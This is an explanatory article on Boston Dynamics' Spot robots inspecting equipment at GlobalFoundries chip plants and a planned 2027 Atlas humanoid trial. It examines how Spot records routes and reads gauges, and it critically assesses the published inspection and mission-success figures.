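# Boston Dynamics robots at GlobalFoundries: wider use of Spot and a planned trial of Atlas

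## What did Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries announce?

On 17 November 2026, the robot maker Boston Dynamics and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries announced wider use of robots in GlobalFoundries' factories. Spot, a four-legged robot that carries cameras and other sensors, will inspect equipment at four sites: Burlington in Vermont, Malta in New York State, Dresden in Germany, and Singapore. From early 2027, the companies will also test Atlas, a humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robot, at GlobalFoundries plants.

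According to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026), Spot has worked at GlobalFoundries in Burlington for more than four years and started more recently in Singapore, so only Malta and Dresden are new sites for it. In June, Subhani's *Singapore key to US chipmaker GlobalFoundries’ quest to equip humanoid robots* (2026) described a Boston Dynamics robot "dog" that helps to maintain equipment in Singapore by detecting heat. Atlas has not worked at GlobalFoundries before, and the companies have given a starting date and some general aims for its trial.

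GlobalFoundries issued the news release, titled "Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries expand robotics collaboration", from Santa Clara, California. Targeted News Service, an agency that redistributes such releases, dates it 17 November. The Korea Herald's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* (2026) gives the date as Wednesday the 18th, probably because the news reached Seoul that morning. The name of the Vermont site also varies, and GlobalFoundries elsewhere places it in Essex Junction, a small city next to Burlington.

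### The two companies

Boston Dynamics, which is majority-owned by the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, makes mobile robots in Waltham, Massachusetts. In a release about the start of Atlas production, it listed three robots in its range: Spot for industrial inspection and public safety, Stretch for moving boxes, and Atlas, which it still described as "in development". In June Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a $100 million plan to turn a large building in Waltham into a robotics and AI centre, with 1,250 new jobs by 2033. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) reported that Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on AI and the Alexa voice assistant, took over as chief executive on 7 October. A customer in another industry is news because Boston Dynamics' plans for Atlas in industry have until now centred on Hyundai. The first factory deployments were to take place at Hyundai's new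 car plant in Georgia, according to a summary on Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage* page.

GlobalFoundries makes chips to other companies' designs. Its factories, called fabs, make the chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The fabs differ, so a robot at GlobalFoundries could work in quite different surroundings depending on the site. Burlington is a 200 mm fab, the older of the two common kinds, which are named for the diameter of their wafers. A manager there says in a Boston Dynamics video that its chips go into communication devices and radio equipment. Dresden uses 300 mm wafers, and the company is spending €1.1 billion to raise the site's capacity above one million wafers a year by the end of 2028 (GlobalFoundries, 2026). Singapore has five fabs on one campus, and GlobalFoundries and the engineering company Siemens are combining their control rooms into a single AI-supported centre,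 according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries opens AI-based facilities control centre in Singapore* (2026).

### Inside a fab

Machines in a fab lay thin films on a wafer, print patterns on them and etch parts of them away. They repeat this cycle many times, until the wafer carries a large number of finished chips. A speck of dust too small to see can spoil a chip, so the work takes place in a cleanroom, where filters remove particles from the air and staff wear suits that keep skin and fibres away from the wafers.

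Much of the supporting equipment stands on the floors below, in the sub-fab, where spaces are cramped, according to International Business Times' *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal* (2026). Pumps there draw air and used gases out of the machines overhead, and pipes carry fresh gas up to them. Wafers do not travel through the sub-fab, and its air need not be as clean. But a failed pump can stop the machine above it and ruin the wafers inside, so a chipmaker has good reason to check its pumps often.

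Spot makes these checks. *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입* (최, 2026) describes it moving among pumps, motors and compressed-gas equipment in Vermont, reading dials and measuring temperatures so that staff learn early of overheating or other signs of trouble. In Singapore, the inspections the companies have counted all took place in sub-fab areas, among pumps and pipes, so they don't show how well any robot would work beside the wafers.

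### A robot that carries sensors and a robot that handles things

GlobalFoundries first adopted Spot as an alternative to fixed sensors. Boston Dynamics' customer case study, *Automating Predictive Maintenance at semiconductor manufacturer GlobalFoundries*, describes the choice at Burlington as either installing thousands of sensors or having one robot carry a set of them from machine to machine. Samantha Garrison, then deputy director of factory automation, judged it uneconomical to fit every piece of equipment with its own sensor because the plant is vast and its equipment stays in service for a long time.

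In this role, Spot walks to a pump, takes a reading and moves on. Its task does not require it to touch the equipment or change anything in the plant. If the reading is wrong, a technician may miss a fault or look for one that does not exist, but a second measurement can reveal the error. Spot can still do harm by falling or blocking someone's way.

최 describes the companies' idea as a division of labour in which Spot does repetitive patrols and checks while Atlas takes on manual work of the kind people do. The idea is for later use, and GlobalFoundries has not named a manual job for Atlas. Atlas is a humanoid, with arms and hands for handling objects. It has to find an object, grip it with suitable force, move it without striking anything and let go in the right place. A mistake at any of these steps could drop a part, bend a fitting or leave a valve in the wrong position.

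*Atlas Enters a Chip Fab Four Years After Spot Learned the Route* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), a commentary, credits Spot's record for GlobalFoundries' decision to try Atlas. This is plausible as a business explanation, because GlobalFoundries has dealt with Boston Dynamics for more than four years and has just chosen to buy more of its inspection work. The technical link is weaker. Spot's good record of walking and measuring shows that GlobalFoundries has the routes, software and staff habits needed to run a mobile robot in its plants, but it is hardly evidence that a different robot can do work with its hands.

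### What the Atlas trial is for

The trial falls under Boston Dynamics' early adopter programme, in which selected customers test Atlas on their own sites. According to Evertiq's report of the release, the companies want to evaluate possible uses for humanoids, learn what integrating them would require, and begin early testing and training for specific tasks. IT之家's Chinese-language report, *格罗方德扩大与波士顿动力合作* (2026), adds that they will assess the customer's readiness, and that the programme complements GlobalFoundries' worldwide effort to improve its employees' AI skills.

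These aims belong to an early stage. The companies still have to evaluate uses for Atlas, so they have not settled on a job for it, or at least have not announced one. "Integration" covers what must be in place around the robot before it can do useful work, such as a connection to the plant's software and rules for people who work near it. "Customer readiness" means whether GlobalFoundries' buildings, procedures and staff are prepared for such a machine. Only the last aim concerns how well Atlas performs a task, and the companies describe even that as a beginning. 최 reports that the companies also plan to establish what performance and safety conditions real use would require, and expects the main test to be whether Atlas can move and work reliably among densely packed equipment and pipes.

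The executives described results for Spot and hopes for Atlas. Pradip Singh, GlobalFoundries' chief manufacturing officer, credits Spot with helping the company "shift from reactive to predictive maintenance", which means servicing machines when measurements suggest they will soon break rather than repairing them afterwards. In 최's article, he said of Atlas only that the test, together with the wider use of Spot, is the next step towards AI-based manufacturing and will help to spread "physical AI", the industry's term for AI that works through robots and other machines. Zack Jackowski, who heads products and technology at Boston Dynamics, said that companies such as GlobalFoundries already gain real operating value from robots and are gathering data that will be useful for later changes in manufacturing. Both men have an interest in the project's success, and in these remarks neither gave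 a figure for that value or promised that Atlas would go into regular use.

### Ninety thousand inspections, and the word "deployed"

International Business Times reports that two Spot robots have carried out 90,000 inspections at GlobalFoundries' Singapore operations since April 2026. This is the number that appears most often in the coverage, and it does not include Spot's four years at Burlington. Each inspection is one reading at one place, so a single round of the sub-fab can produce many of them.

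A more serious misreading is that Atlas has already been deployed. On the day of the announcement, the headline of The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) described Hyundai's humanoid as "Deployed to Semiconductor Factory". The next day The Korea Daily used "deployed" again, above a summary stating that Atlas "will begin field testing". The Korean headline over 최's article also describes Atlas as going into the fab, but the article itself puts the first tests in early 2027. The word "deployed" is accurate for Spot, which does routine work at two of the four sites and is included in plans for the others, but it is premature for Atlas by at least a few months.

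The reports of the release don't mention an order for Atlas. A customer that tests a robot may then order some, ask for changes or drop the idea, and the aims of this programme are compatible with any of these outcomes.

### First at what?

Most reports call GlobalFoundries the first to do something with a humanoid, but they differ on what.

| Claim about GlobalFoundries | Who makes it | What would disprove it |
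|---|---|---|
| First customer outside the car industry to test Atlas in the early adopter programme | Evertiq, citing the release; The Korea Herald in similar words | An earlier participant from another industry |
| First chipmaker to test Atlas through the programme | International Business Times | An earlier participant that makes chips |
| First chipmaker to test humanoid robots | GlobalFoundries, in a sub-heading of the release carried by Targeted News Service; 최, citing the company | An earlier test of any maker's humanoid by another chipmaker |
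| First customer outside Hyundai | Nexithon Technologies | An earlier Atlas customer of any kind outside the Hyundai group |

The broad claim about chipmakers and humanoids appears in the release's sub-heading, "GlobalFoundries to become first semiconductor manufacturer to test humanoid robots". The agency's copy has an ellipsis after "robots", so the original line may go on to limit the claim, for instance to Boston Dynamics' own programme. 최 attributes the claim to the company without any such limit. Evertiq also takes the claim about the car industry from the release, and adds that the companies call the programme the first of its kind in semiconductor manufacturing, which could describe either the broad claim or a narrower one.

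Boston Dynamics knows who has tested Atlas, so it is a credible source for claims that concern only its own robot and programme. It doesn't have the same knowledge of every other chipmaker's factories. The broad claim would be false if one of them had tried another manufacturer's humanoid, even briefly and without publicity.

"First customer outside Hyundai" seems to overstate the companies' statement about the car industry, which would still be true if a rival carmaker had tested Atlas. Nexithon Technologies also reports in the same article that Boston Dynamics had committed its 2026 production of Atlas to Hyundai and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The claim might still be correct, but only if DeepMind, which is fitting its AI models to the robot, counts as a research partner instead of a customer.

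### What the companies did not disclose

Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries have not named a task for Atlas or the number of robots in the trial, as a second Chinese report noted the day after the announcement, IT之家's *波士顿动力人形机器人首次进入半导体制造领域，Atlas明年在格罗方德工厂测试* (2026). Nexithon Technologies lists further gaps. Together the missing terms are:

- The number of Atlas robots. A single machine under close supervision would be a much smaller undertaking than a group working in shifts.
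- The host fab. GlobalFoundries speaks of its plants in general, and the four sites that will use Spot are not necessarily sites for Atlas.
- The first task. Without it an outsider cannot tell whether Atlas would work in the cleanroom, in the sub-fab or in some less sensitive part of the site such as a storeroom, or what would count as doing the job well.
- The price. It is unknown what the programme costs, or whether GlobalFoundries pays the full cost of a trial from which Boston Dynamics also stands to learn.
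- A timetable for production use. "Early 2027" is when testing starts. The companies have set no date by which Atlas should be doing regular work.

Companies often keep prices private, and these two may not have chosen a task or a fab yet, since one of the programme's aims is to find suitable uses. The missing details are therefore not in themselves a sign of trouble, but they mean GlobalFoundries could keep all its public promises about Atlas by using one robot at one site for a short time.

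## How does Spot inspect a chip plant?

Spot inspects a plant by repeating a round that an operator has already steered it through. On the first round, the operator drives Spot past the equipment, marks where it should take readings and saves the recording. Spot can then make the round alone. Boston Dynamics calls this a mission. The company and several others whose software works with Spot have published instructions for setting up missions. These instructions describe normal practice at industrial sites, and GlobalFoundries may do some things differently.

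### Recording a route

Cognite, which makes software for industrial data, tells operators to clear the area of obstacles before recording a map. In *Record a map*, a guide from the drone and robot software company DroneDeploy, the operator starts with Spot on its charging dock, enters the dock's identification number, undocks the robot and drives it through the area by remote control. The operator then brings Spot back within sight of the dock and ends the recording. Software turns the recording into a map, which can take a while if the area is large.

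The recording produces a map and a mission. DroneDeploy's *GraphNav* explains that the map defines the area Spot can navigate, and the mission is the sequence of actions it should carry out there. Because the two are separate, staff can add a short mission, such as a check of a few troublesome pumps, without recording the whole area again.

The operator marks an inspection point by attaching an action to a place on the route. According to *Part 5*, a Boston Dynamics tutorial on collecting data, the operator defines the action on the controller tablet by choosing which sensors' data to save, then adds it while recording the mission. Boston Dynamics' *Autonomy* states that any robot in the customer's fleet can later use the saved map, so a second Spot at the same site doesn't need its own recording.

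Boston Dynamics' *Autonomy Technical Summary* describes Spot's map as a graph, a set of points (waypoints) joined by links (edges). Each waypoint stores the shapes that the robot's cameras detected around it, and each edge stores the distance and direction to a neighbouring waypoint. The graph is "locally consistent", meaning that nearby waypoints are positioned correctly relative to each other, but small errors can add up over a long walk. For example, if Spot misjudged its own movement by 1%, a 300-metre loop would seem to end three metres from where it started.

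Printed markers called fiducials correct this drift. Staff put them up along the route, and they have square black-and-white patterns that look a little like QR codes. When the robot's cameras pick up the same marker twice during a recording, the software can treat both sightings as the same place and join the two parts of the route. Boston Dynamics' *GraphNav Map Structure* requires the marker to be less than four metres away both times, the measurement error to be low, and the new link to avoid obstacles. A map of several floors needs at least one marker on each floor, and more are better.

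Cognite also recommends markers on stretches with few features for the robot to navigate by, such as long white walls. A sub-fab is full of equipment, but its rows of pumps may look much alike, and a marker would help the software tell them apart.

### Walking the round

When a mission starts, Spot uses a marker on its dock to establish its position. The software then compares the shapes around the robot with those stored for nearby waypoints and keeps updating its estimate of the robot's position. Accuracy matters most at the inspection points, because if Spot stops 20 centimetres from the intended place, its camera may cut off the edge of a dial or photograph it from a different angle.

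Spot's legs let one robot cover several floors. In a video about the first Burlington test, Dan Zuba, speaking for the Florida software company Levatas, said Spot can go up and down stairs and walk through snow. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* has separate instructions for stairs and for getting the robot back on its feet.

A cart or ladder may later be in the way on a route that was clear during the recording. Spot's cameras measure the distance to nearby objects, and the robot steps around them where there is room. Zuba pointed out that Spot on its own can detect an object in front of it but can't identify it. That is usually enough for walking, but an inspection also requires software that can interpret the images, which Levatas supplied at Burlington.

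At each inspection point, Spot stops, aims the chosen sensor and saves a reading. After the last point, it walks back to the dock and recharges. Staff can download the data manually or set the robot to upload it automatically. Boston Dynamics sells Orbit, a program for managing robots and the data they collect. The company says Orbit shows what each robot is doing and keeps a visual history of the site, so a technician who suspects a fault in a pump can look back at earlier pictures of it.

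### What Spot measures

The sensors that Spot carries can reveal quite different faults, and GlobalFoundries is known to use only some of them.

| Reading | Faults it can reveal | Use at GlobalFoundries |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal image of a pump or motor | Worn bearing, overload, blocked cooling | Burlington and Singapore |
| Photograph of an analogue gauge | Pressure or another quantity outside its normal range | Burlington |
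| Sound | Escaping compressed air or other gas | None reported |
| Ordinary camera image | Spill, misplaced object, low liquid level | Expansion planned; present extent unclear |

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, which every surface gives off more strongly as it gets hotter. A bearing that is wearing out produces more friction and therefore more heat, often well before it fails. The camera measures only the outside of the equipment, and Data Center Dynamics, a trade outlet that covered the Burlington test, called these readings external temperature checks. A fault deep inside a pump shows up only once its heat reaches the casing. Bare, shiny metal also gives off less infrared than painted metal at the same temperature, so it can look cooler than it is. Comparing new images of a pump with earlier ones avoids much of this second problem, because the surface stays the same.

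Acoustic imaging locates gas leaks by sound. Gas escaping through a small hole hisses, partly at pitches too high for people to hear. The sound reaches each of the imager's microphones at a slightly different moment, and software uses these differences to calculate the direction of the leak and mark it on a picture. Boston Dynamics presented acoustic imaging for Spot together with a new camera, Spot Cam 2, according to The Robot Report's coverage of software release 5.1. The method can't identify the gas, so a fab that uses toxic gases would still need its gas detectors.

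Ordinary photographs show what a person would notice by looking during an inspection round. Boston Dynamics says its software can check for puddles, debris and damaged conveyor belts. It can also check sight glasses, the small windows that show the level of liquid in a tank or pipe. 최 reports that GlobalFoundries has announced plans to use Spot's visual inspection to more than double the amount of inspection work. The article doesn't specify which checks the company will add, or by when.

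### From a photograph of a gauge to a number

An analogue gauge shows its reading with a needle on a printed scale and sends no electronic signal. A person or a program has to read the dial before the plant can store the reading as a number.

A common way to program this relies on geometry. The software finds the dial in the photograph and locates the centre around which the needle turns, the tip of the needle, and at least two scale marks with known values. It works out the angle of each. On an evenly spaced scale, the share of the total angle that the needle has covered equals the reading's share of the total range:

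reading = lowest value + (needle angle − lowest mark's angle) ÷ (highest mark's angle − lowest mark's angle) × (highest value − lowest value)

A gauge might run from 0 to 10 bar (one bar is about the air pressure at sea level), with the 0 mark at 45° and the 10 mark at 315°, measured clockwise from the bottom of the dial. The scale then covers 270°. In the photograph, the needle's tip is 91 pixels to the right of the centre and 178 pixels above it. The angle whose tangent is 91 ÷ 178 is 27°, so the needle points 27° to the right of straight up, or 180 + 27 = 207° clockwise from the bottom. It has moved 207 − 45 = 162° from zero, which is 0.6 of the scale, so the pressure is 6.0 bar.

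The accuracy of the reading depends on the quality of the picture. The needle in this example is 200 pixels long, so misplacing its tip by one pixel would change the reading by about 0.01 bar. If the camera were farther away and the needle were 20 pixels long, the same error would change the reading by about 0.1 bar.

The camera's position matters more. Seen from 40° to one side, a round dial looks like an ellipse about a quarter narrower than it is tall. Software that applied the formula directly to this picture would get roughly 5.75 bar instead of 6.0. It can avoid the error by first stretching the ellipse back into a circle. Spot also stops at almost the same place each time, so an uncorrected error stays about the same between rounds and the readings still show when pressure falls.

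Misreading the scale can cause a far larger error than misplacing the needle. Many pressure gauges have a second ring of numbers in pounds per square inch, on which the needle in the example would point to 87. A program that took the number from this ring and the unit from the other would report 87 bar at a healthy pump. Some instruments are even harder to read because they have several needles, each showing a different decimal place.

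### The Burlington test and what followed

GlobalFoundries first tested Spot at Burlington, its 200 mm fab in Vermont. Nexithon Technologies dates Boston Dynamics' case study of the work there to 2022, which is consistent with Evertiq's report that the company has used Spot for more than four years. In a Boston Dynamics video about the test, a participant says staff from GlobalFoundries, Boston Dynamics and Levatas set up automated inspections together over a week.

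Samantha Garrison, a manager at GlobalFoundries, said the team got the automated mission working in about half a day. They spent the remaining time learning what Spot could do and thinking about further uses, and the fab kept running while they worked. That is very quick for new factory equipment, but it covers only the mission. Garrison did not say how long Levatas needed to prepare software for Burlington's gauges, which may well have taken longer than recording a route.

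Levatas built computer vision models for the gauges and motors at the site. These models are programs that learn from example pictures to recognise things in new ones. David Milone said in the video that the models would convert gauge readings into digital data and monitor equipment temperatures. According to Data Center Dynamics, Levatas's software could also run on a camera drone.

Garrison said the test was meant to prove that Spot could reach all the inspection points and that the vision software could get the required information from the data. She spoke as if both had worked, but the video and accompanying text give no accuracy figure and don't compare the software's readings with a technician's. Data Center Dynamics noted that the companies had not said at that point whether GlobalFoundries would buy a robot.

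GlobalFoundries evidently went ahead, because Spot still makes its rounds at Burlington. It is less clear how much the work has achieved. According to the text published with the video, GlobalFoundries planned to use Spot's data to build models that predict when equipment needs maintenance. In its case study, Boston Dynamics presents better prediction as an outcome and calls the data "instrumental in reducing downtime", but it doesn't give the hours of downtime before and after. The supporting quotes from Garrison come from the original video. The case study lists Zuba as an employee of Boston Dynamics instead of Levatas, so Boston Dynamics probably wrote or revised it some time after the test.

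The case study also refers to "thousands of inspection points", and GlobalFoundries' manufacturing chief used the same phrase in November 2026. This suggests a programme much larger than a single demonstration. The phrase doesn't show how many robots work at Burlington, how often they visit each point or how many faults they have found. Neither Evertiq nor 최 mentions Levatas in their reports on the new agreement, and it is unclear whether Levatas's models still read Burlington's gauges.

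### Trained models and general models

Software built for particular gauges suits a plant that changes slowly, because the developer knows in advance which dials the robot will visit, what their scales are and roughly where the camera will be, and can test the software on each dial. But when the plant replaces a gauge with a different type, or its operators want the robot to look for puddles as well, someone has to collect new examples and train or adjust a model.

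Since 2025, Boston Dynamics has moved towards more general software for Spot's visual inspections. It released version 5.0 of the software for Spot and Orbit in May 2025. According to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update*, the next release added AIVI-Learning (AIVI is short for AI visual inspection), which uses AI models on the company's own servers, and the company described this as a first step towards software that keeps learning about a customer's site. The Robot Report adds that the company could then introduce new inspections without updating Orbit, and that the system could use pictures from the robot's body and from the gripper on its optional arm, which can reach into dark or awkward places.

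In April 2026, Boston Dynamics integrated AIVI-Learning with Google's Gemini models, including Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google DeepMind model for interpreting physical surroundings. These vision-language models answer plain-language questions about an image, so a user can ask whether there is liquid on the floor without first supplying hundreds of pictures of wet floors. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics integrates Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics model into Spot inspection platform* (2026) describes the aim as going beyond basic detection to more complex reasoning about what is in the image.

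According to Boston Dynamics' *AIVI-Learning Now Powered by Google Gemini Robotics*, all customers enrolled in AIVI-Learning had moved to the new version by 8 April. The new version can estimate how full a sight glass is from 0 to 100%, count pallets and detect puddles, and it shows the reasoning behind an answer so that users can check it. Gauge reading was new to the system, so other software must have read Burlington's dials before then.

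The best public accuracy figures come from the model's developer. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, report the share of instrument readings that each of Google's models got right:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robotics-ER 1.6, with "agentic vision" | 93% |
| Robotics-ER 1.6, without it | 86% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model | 67% |
| Robotics-ER 1.5, the previous robotics model | 23% |

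"Agentic vision" is Google's name for letting the model work on the picture in steps. The model zooms in on small details, marks points on the dial, and writes and runs short pieces of code that calculate proportions and intervals, much like the angle calculation above. It then uses its general knowledge to interpret the result. The older robotics model cannot do this, but most of the improvement does not depend on agentic vision. Without it, the new model still scored 63 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Adding it halved the error rate, from 14% to 7%.

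Graesser and Xu say the model can read instruments such as round pressure gauges, vertical level indicators and digital displays. They do not state how many pictures the test contained, where the pictures came from or how close an answer had to be to count as correct. The margin of error matters in a fab because an answer within 5% of the full scale might be good enough to show that a pump is running, but too coarse to reveal a slow loss of pressure.

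If the 93% accuracy applied to a plant's own gauges, a round of 200 dials would produce about 14 wrong readings. Familiar gauges and a fixed camera position could improve that result, and poor light or dirty glass could worsen it. The companies report a 99% success rate for Spot's missions in Singapore, but that figure does not measure how accurately the software reads a dial.

A newer model followed in July. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it was more accurate than the models they compared it with in a test covering ten types of instrument, including rulers and liquid thermometers. Because this test was broader, its results are hard to compare directly with the 93% figure. Hansen and Xu also show the model directing Spot to fetch a snack, which demonstrates a different skill.

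Boston Dynamics said its experience in industrial plants had shown that general models need to be adapted to their field before they perform reliably, according to a talk description on Google Cloud's *Orbit AI learning* event page. Moore (2026) was also cautious about the April model in *See Spot Reason*, written for the trade magazine Assembly under a headline that called readiness for manufacturing a continuing challenge.

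To adapt its models, AIVI-Learning requires customers to share their data with Boston Dynamics, which uses it to train and improve them. For a chipmaker, this means that pictures from inside its plants leave its own systems. Boston Dynamics also updates the models on its servers without any action by the customer. It presents this as a benefit, and the updates could make readings more accurate. But an update could also shift the readings of a gauge that has not changed, so a plant that follows small trends would want to know when each update happened. GlobalFoundries has announced more visual inspection, but the reports on its plans do not name AIVI-Learning as the software it will use.

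### From a reading to a repair

A single reading is of limited use unless someone knows what is normal for that machine. The simplest rule is a fixed limit. For example, the software might raise an alert if a pump's casing is hotter than 70 °C. A rule based on a trend can give an earlier warning. Suppose a casing has stayed at 52 °C for months and then begins to warm by 2 °C a week. It would take nine weeks to reach the limit, but the rise would be clear enough to justify a closer look after three or four weeks. Levatas offered Burlington both kinds of warning. Zuba spoke of alerts for equipment that is too hot and for readings that show something "trending".

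Wrong readings complicate either rule. A plant can reduce false alarms by waiting for two abnormal readings in a row, or by sending the robot back for another picture. If errors occurred at random in 7% of readings, two in a row would happen about once in 200 times. But errors in reading gauges are often not random. A reflection on the glass that causes a wrong reading today may still be there tomorrow and cause the same mistake again. A person can often resolve the question in seconds by looking at the photograph, which is a good reason to keep it along with the number.

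Orbit can send information to a computerised maintenance management system, which many plants use to record faults and schedule repairs. An alert could then open a maintenance order that already contains the location, the reading and the picture. The accounts of Burlington mention alerts to the facility team but not automatic orders, so it is unclear whether GlobalFoundries uses this function.

Technicians still make most of the decisions and do all of the repairs. They set the limits, judge whether an alert is real and find the cause, since a hot motor may have a bad bearing, a blocked fan or a heavier load than usual. If a pump needs work, they agree on a time with production staff, because stopping the pump may also stop the machine upstairs. The technicians then isolate the pump, repair or replace it and check that it works. They also maintain the inspection system, for example by re-recording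 part of a route after equipment has moved.

Spot's rounds also leave gaps between readings. In its case study, Boston Dynamics treats periodic visits as enough for Burlington's long-lived equipment. That is sound for a bearing that wears out over weeks, but a pump that seizes within minutes could fail between visits, and only a continuous sensor or a person who happens to be nearby would catch it in time.

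## What do 90,000 inspections show, and does the robot pay for itself?

The fullest public record of Spot's work at GlobalFoundries comes from Singapore. The companies say two robots there have walked nearly 900 kilometres since April 2026 and completed more than 90,000 inspections in sub-fab areas, with a 99% success rate. Several outlets printed these figures, but all seem to have relied on the same source, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figures. Nexithon Technologies traces every operational number in its article to the 17 November release, and Evertiq and International Business Times also credit the companies.

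The counts are easy to believe because a robot's software can log distance and readings automatically. But they measure how much Spot did, while a chipmaker pays for faults found in time and technician hours freed for other work.

### What the totals imply

The companies said the count began in April but did not give the day, so it had run for 201 to 230 days by the announcement. If the two robots shared the work equally and operated every day, each made about 195 to 225 inspections and walked about 2 kilometres a day, averaging one inspection every 10 metres.

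Walking 2 kilometres and taking 210 readings is a fairly light day for a robot. At an assumed speed of one metre per second, the walking takes a little over half an hour. If each reading took 20 seconds, also an assumption, the readings would add 70 minutes. Even at a minute per reading, the robot would finish in about four hours and have the rest of the day for charging. Still, the pair seem busy by the standards of a few years ago. Boston Dynamics reported that Spot robots walked more than 14,500 kilometres across its customers' sites in 2022, and the two Singapore robots covered about 6% of that distance in less than eight months.

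Nexithon Technologies reports that GlobalFoundries moved 875 routine inspections onto Spot in two weeks and can more than double that number with the robot's visual inspection features. The 875 probably refers to Singapore, because it comes directly after the Singapore totals, but the article doesn't say so. 최 also reports a plan to more than double the inspection work but doesn't mention the 875, and Evertiq's article contains neither claim.

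It is also unclear what the figure of 875 refers to. The most natural reading is 875 separate places or checks on the robots' list. If the robots had the whole list from the start, they visited each point about 100 times, or roughly every two days on average. The frequency could vary widely between points, for example if Spot checks critical pumps daily and the rest once a week. Daily or weekly totals fit less well. At 875 inspections a day, the robots would have made at least 175,000 by mid-November, nearly twice the reported number. At 875 a week, they would have made fewer than 30,000.

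GlobalFoundries might double the load by adding 875 new places to inspect or by adding new checks at the existing stops. With 875 more places, robots working at the present pace would reach each point only every four days. A new check at an existing stop might be a photograph of the floor beside a pump whose temperature Spot already measures. Such checks would take little extra walking, and the number of inspections would rise quickly without Spot covering any more equipment. Two robots could handle either option because the daily load is light.

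### Why mission success is not accuracy

Evertiq gives the 99% as a plain success rate, directly after the number of inspections, and a reader could easily conclude that 99 of every 100 readings were correct. International Business Times, Nexithon Technologies and 최 all call it a mission success rate. The companies have not said how many missions the robots made. The number of failures behind the 99% depends on the length of a round:

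| Inspections per mission (assumed) | Missions needed for 90,000 inspections | Failed missions at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,500 | 45 |
| 100 | 900 | 9 |
| 200 | 450 | 4 or 5 |

With short rounds, something went wrong about every five days. With long ones, it happened less than once a month.

The rate also depends on what the companies count as success. If Spot skips two pumps because a ladder is in the way and then returns to its dock, a plant could record the round as a success or a failure. PC Gamer's *Rare upgraded AI pupper will help save us from another chip shortage* describes a setting that lets an operator either allow Spot to walk around obstacles or keep it on its path. If Spot has to stay on its path, a cart in the aisle could end a round it would otherwise have finished. If a technician moves the cart, the round may count as a success, and the rate would not show that anyone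 had helped.

None of this shows whether the readings are good. Spot could complete every mission with a smeared lens and bring back 200 useless photographs each time. It could also take 199 perfect readings and then break down at the last stop of a round.

GlobalFoundries could measure Spot's accuracy by having technicians read a sample of gauges shortly before or after the robot does, without seeing its answers, and then comparing the results. If Spot made no errors in 300 readings, the plant could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would get through 300 readings without a mistake only about one time in 20. At a minute per reading, the technicians would need only five hours. The sample would have to include many different gauges, since software that misreads one dial may misread it every time. GlobalFoundries may well have made such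 a comparison at Burlington or Singapore, but the companies have published no results.

### How many alerts would be real?

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of the 90,000 readings came from equipment with a fault, that the software caught 95% of those, and that it raised a false alarm on 1% of readings from healthy equipment. These rates are invented, and GlobalFoundries' actual rates could be much better or worse.

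There would then be 90 readings from faulty equipment, and the software would raise an alert on about 86 of them. The other 89,910 readings would produce about 900 false alarms. Technicians would receive some 985 alerts, of which fewer than one in eleven was real. In general:

share of alerts that are real = (fault rate × share caught) ÷ (fault rate × share caught + healthy rate × false alarm rate)

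The false alarm rate has by far the largest effect on this result. If the software caught every fault instead of 95% of them, the share of alerts that were real would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If it raised a false alarm on 0.1% of healthy readings instead of 1%, that share would rise to almost half.

The 900 false alarms may be less of a problem in practice. They would come to about four a day, and many would have the same few causes, such as a pipe that always looks hot to the camera. Once a technician corrects the limit for that pipe, its alarms stop. The 90 faulty readings might also come from only nine machines, since a bearing that runs hot for three weeks would appear in about ten readings if Spot passed it every two days. If Spot missed a fault on one pass, it would usually find it on the next, two days later.

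### The figures that are missing

To judge the value of the Singapore work, an outsider would need at least five more numbers from GlobalFoundries:

| Missing figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Faults found | Inspections are useful only if some of them lead to repairs that the plant needed |
| Faults missed | A robot that finds 20 faults has done well if there were 21 and badly if there were 100 |
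| False alarms | Each one takes a technician's time, and too many teach staff to ignore alerts |
| Human interventions | Someone may have to free, restart or carry the robot, and that work reduces the saving |
| Downtime avoided | This is probably the largest possible benefit, and the hardest to measure |

Subhani's article suggests a sixth, in a caption to a photograph supplied by GlobalFoundries, which describes the robot in Singapore as reporting possible problems "along with recommended solutions". How often those recommendations were right, and how often technicians followed them, would indicate whether the software adds anything to the temperature reading.

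Nexithon Technologies concludes that four years of using Spot have shown how often a person has to intervene, what happens after a fault and whether a robot makes extra work for technicians. GlobalFoundries' staff may know these things, but the published figures don't include them.

Missed faults are hard to count because they produce no alert. For every breakdown on Spot's route, the plant would have to check whether earlier readings had shown any sign of it. Avoided downtime is even harder to count, because a technician who replaces a hot bearing can't know whether it would have failed that week or lasted another year.

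The usual solution is to compare breakdowns with and without the robot. GlobalFoundries has an unusually good chance to do this because the new agreement will soon bring Spot to Malta and Dresden. The company could record unplanned stops at both fabs for several months, then start Spot at one before the other and see whether stops fall only at the first. The fabs have different equipment, so the comparison would be rough, but it would be much better evidence than another count of inspections.

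### Fixed sensors or a mobile one

GlobalFoundries chose Spot over fixed sensors at Burlington largely on grounds of cost, but Boston Dynamics' case study gives no prices for either option.

A fixed sensor costs more than its purchase price. Someone has to mount it, power it, connect it to the network and check it periodically. Replacing an old pressure gauge with an electronic one may also mean shutting off and opening a gas line, while a robot can photograph the existing gauge from outside. The plant pays these costs again for each machine. With Spot, most of the cost comes at the start, and adding another inspection point takes only a few minutes of an operator's time.

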